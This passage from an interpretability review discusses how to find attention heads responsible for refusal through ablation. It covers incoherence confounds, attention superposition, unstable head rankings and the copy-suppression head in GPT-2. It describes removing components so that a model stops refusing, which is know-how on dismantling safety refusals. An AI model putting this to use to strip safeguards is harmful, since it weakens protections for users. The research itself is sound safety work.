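Removing heads can also damage a model so badly that it stops refusing because it no longer makes sense. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers 5. After an ablation, it refuses 40, answers 10, and produces incoherent text for the other 50. Counting refusals with a phrase matcher would show a fall from 95% to 40%, while counting harmful answers with a judge would show a rise from 5% to 10%. The first result suggests that the heads are important for refusal, and the second that they hardly matter.

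*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B separately, and no removal reduced refusal. Removing the first attention layer, or all attention layers, reduced refusals to zero, but only because the model produced gibberish.

If removing a head leaves the model unable to explain how to bake bread, its failure to refuse a harmful request is little evidence that the head contributes to refusal. To catch such cases, researchers can sort answers into refusals, coherent answers to the request, and everything else, and report all three. It also helps to run the usual checks of testing the model on harmless requests and removing random heads for comparison.

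### When a head is the wrong unit

A model might spread a single computation over several heads, or pack parts of several computations into one head. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the way a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The tests so far rely on the assumption that a head does only one thing and that no other head contributes to it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer models trained on patterns such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head can't handle both patterns by attending to the 0, because it would copy the same information from the 0 whether the current token was 1 or 2. When there were more of these conflicting patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

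Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) worked out how a simpler model with two heads does it. In simplified form, head A attends to the current token and promotes the word that would complete the pattern. Head B attends to the 0 if there is one and writes nothing. If there is no 0, head B attends to the current token and cancels head A. With invented numbers, the score for "4" after a "1" looks like this:

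| | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 appeared earlier | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 did not appear | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Head B and another head together implement an "if" rule that neither implements alone. Removing head B makes the model predict "4" after every "1", so a researcher might wrongly conclude that head B suppresses "4". The trained model was messier, with each head playing both roles for different patterns. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right name for the mechanism once they understood it.

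Something similar could happen with refusal. One head might promote refusal whenever the prompt contains "kill", while another cancels this effect when the thing to be killed is a computer process. Removing the second head would make the model refuse harmless programming questions. The head would then appear to reduce refusal in general, although it does so only for questions about killing processes.

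Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — January 2024* illustrates packing more directly with a different toy model. Researchers defined five separate attention behaviours and trained the model to reproduce their combined output using only two heads. The model arranged the five behaviours in a regular geometric pattern across the two heads, much as earlier toy models had arranged concepts across too few neurons. This happened only when each behaviour moved a narrow range of information. Because the tasks were artificial and designed to make sharing likely, the results show that heads can share functions, but not how often they do in a real model.

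In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported preliminary evidence from an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, called a multitoken transcoder, with 100,000 features. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads:

$$A_f = \sum_h c_{fh}\,A_h$$

Here $A_h$ is the pattern of head $h$, and the weight $c_{fh}$ measures how much feature $f$ draws on that head. In a second version, trained for comparison, every feature had to use a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many features active at once to match the first version's accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked words that seemed unrelated.

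A more restricted replacement nearly always does somewhat worse, so a drop in performance isn't surprising here. The size of the drop and the loss of interpretability are better evidence that functions in this model are spread across heads. They may also be spread across layers, since features trained on two layers together needed about half as many active at once as features trained on the same layers separately. Individual heads still had some meaning as units, because features for continuing a repeated sequence relied mainly on heads already known to do this.

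If refusal is spread out in this way, it would be better to remove a feature than a head. For example, a refusal feature might draw equally on two heads, one of which also helps the model close quotation marks. Removing that head would remove only half of the refusal feature and make the model worse at closing quotation marks, while removing the feature from both heads would remove all of it without affecting punctuation.

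Kamath and colleagues made roughly this kind of edit when they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature only from the calculation of where certain heads attend. But features come from a trained approximation that always leaves something out, and a person or another model has to label them. Multitoken transcoders also take the original heads' attention patterns as given, so they show what information moves and where, but not why the heads attend there.

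### Rankings that change

Searches for refusal heads usually end in a ranked list, and the order can change with the mix of prompts because an average over all requests can hide a head that matters for only one kind. Suppose removing one head lowers the refusal score by 3 on requests about weapons and by 0 on requests about fraud, while removing another lowers it by 1 on both. If half the test set is about weapons, the first head ranks higher, with an average drop of 1.5 compared with 1. If only a fifth is about weapons, the first head's average drop falls to 0.6 and the second ranks higher. This is a realistic concern, since Rushing and Nanda found that heads tend to have a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens.

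The measured effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of removing a layer varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so they averaged over 15 prompts. The type of ablation can also reverse the sign of an effect. One head in the last layer of Pythia-160M promoted the correct token, yet setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised that token's score, purely because of rescaling. Zhou and colleagues' two ablations in Llama-2 produced almost entirely different top-ten lists, which may be an extreme case of the same sensitivity.

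Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects were only weakly correlated outside the late layers, so two careful researchers could rank the parts of the same model quite differently. A sensible check is to repeat the ranking on new prompts, with several replacements and more than one score, and see which heads stay near the top. Heads in separately trained models have to be compared by what they do, because head 7 in layer 10 of one model has no particular relation to head 7 in layer 10 of another.

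### One head that researchers did explain

Studying a single head can still be informative. McDougall and colleagues described most of what head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small does on ordinary text. Earlier work on narrow tasks had found that this head pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but its main role on a wider range of text turned out to be useful.

One role a head can play is copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once tend to reappear. The head responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

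The evidence comes from several directions. Using the model's weights, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of tokens the strongest match was that same token. Then they restricted the head so that it could do almost nothing except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

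$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions when the head is either restricted or removed, meaning its direct effect is replaced by an average. For example, if $D$ is 0.100 after removal and 0.023 after restriction, the share explained is 77%. The reported result was 76.9%. Comparing the two is a much stronger test than removal alone because it checks a specific account of what the head does.

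Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. In the John and Mary task, removing the three heads that copy the right name leaves two copy-suppressing heads with less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads. Backup heads did much of the rest by attending more to the name once the name-copying heads had stopped copying it. A test that removed only the name-copying heads would therefore have underestimated their contribution.

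The account doesn't predict exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and the calculation of where the head attends uses an idealised input. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia models, but they don't claim to understand the mechanism in those models.

A refusal head would be harder to explain in this way. Copy suppression connects a token to the same token, so researchers can use the weights to check it across the whole vocabulary. Whether a request is harmful depends on a combination of words rather than a single token, and a head in the middle layers receives this information as a direction that earlier components have built up. Most of the GPT-2 head's effect goes straight to the output, whereas a refusal head may act through many later heads and MLPs whose outputs can change when it is removed. Researchers can also find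 plenty of examples of copy suppression in ordinary text, but they need a collected set of requests to study refusal.

In principle, a researcher could run a comparable test by restricting a proposed refusal head so that it only passes on a signal of harm. They would then check whether the model's answers stay the same on harmful requests, on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on ordinary text. If the head also does something unrelated, the restriction should change the model's answers on ordinary text, even if the model still refuses every harmful request.
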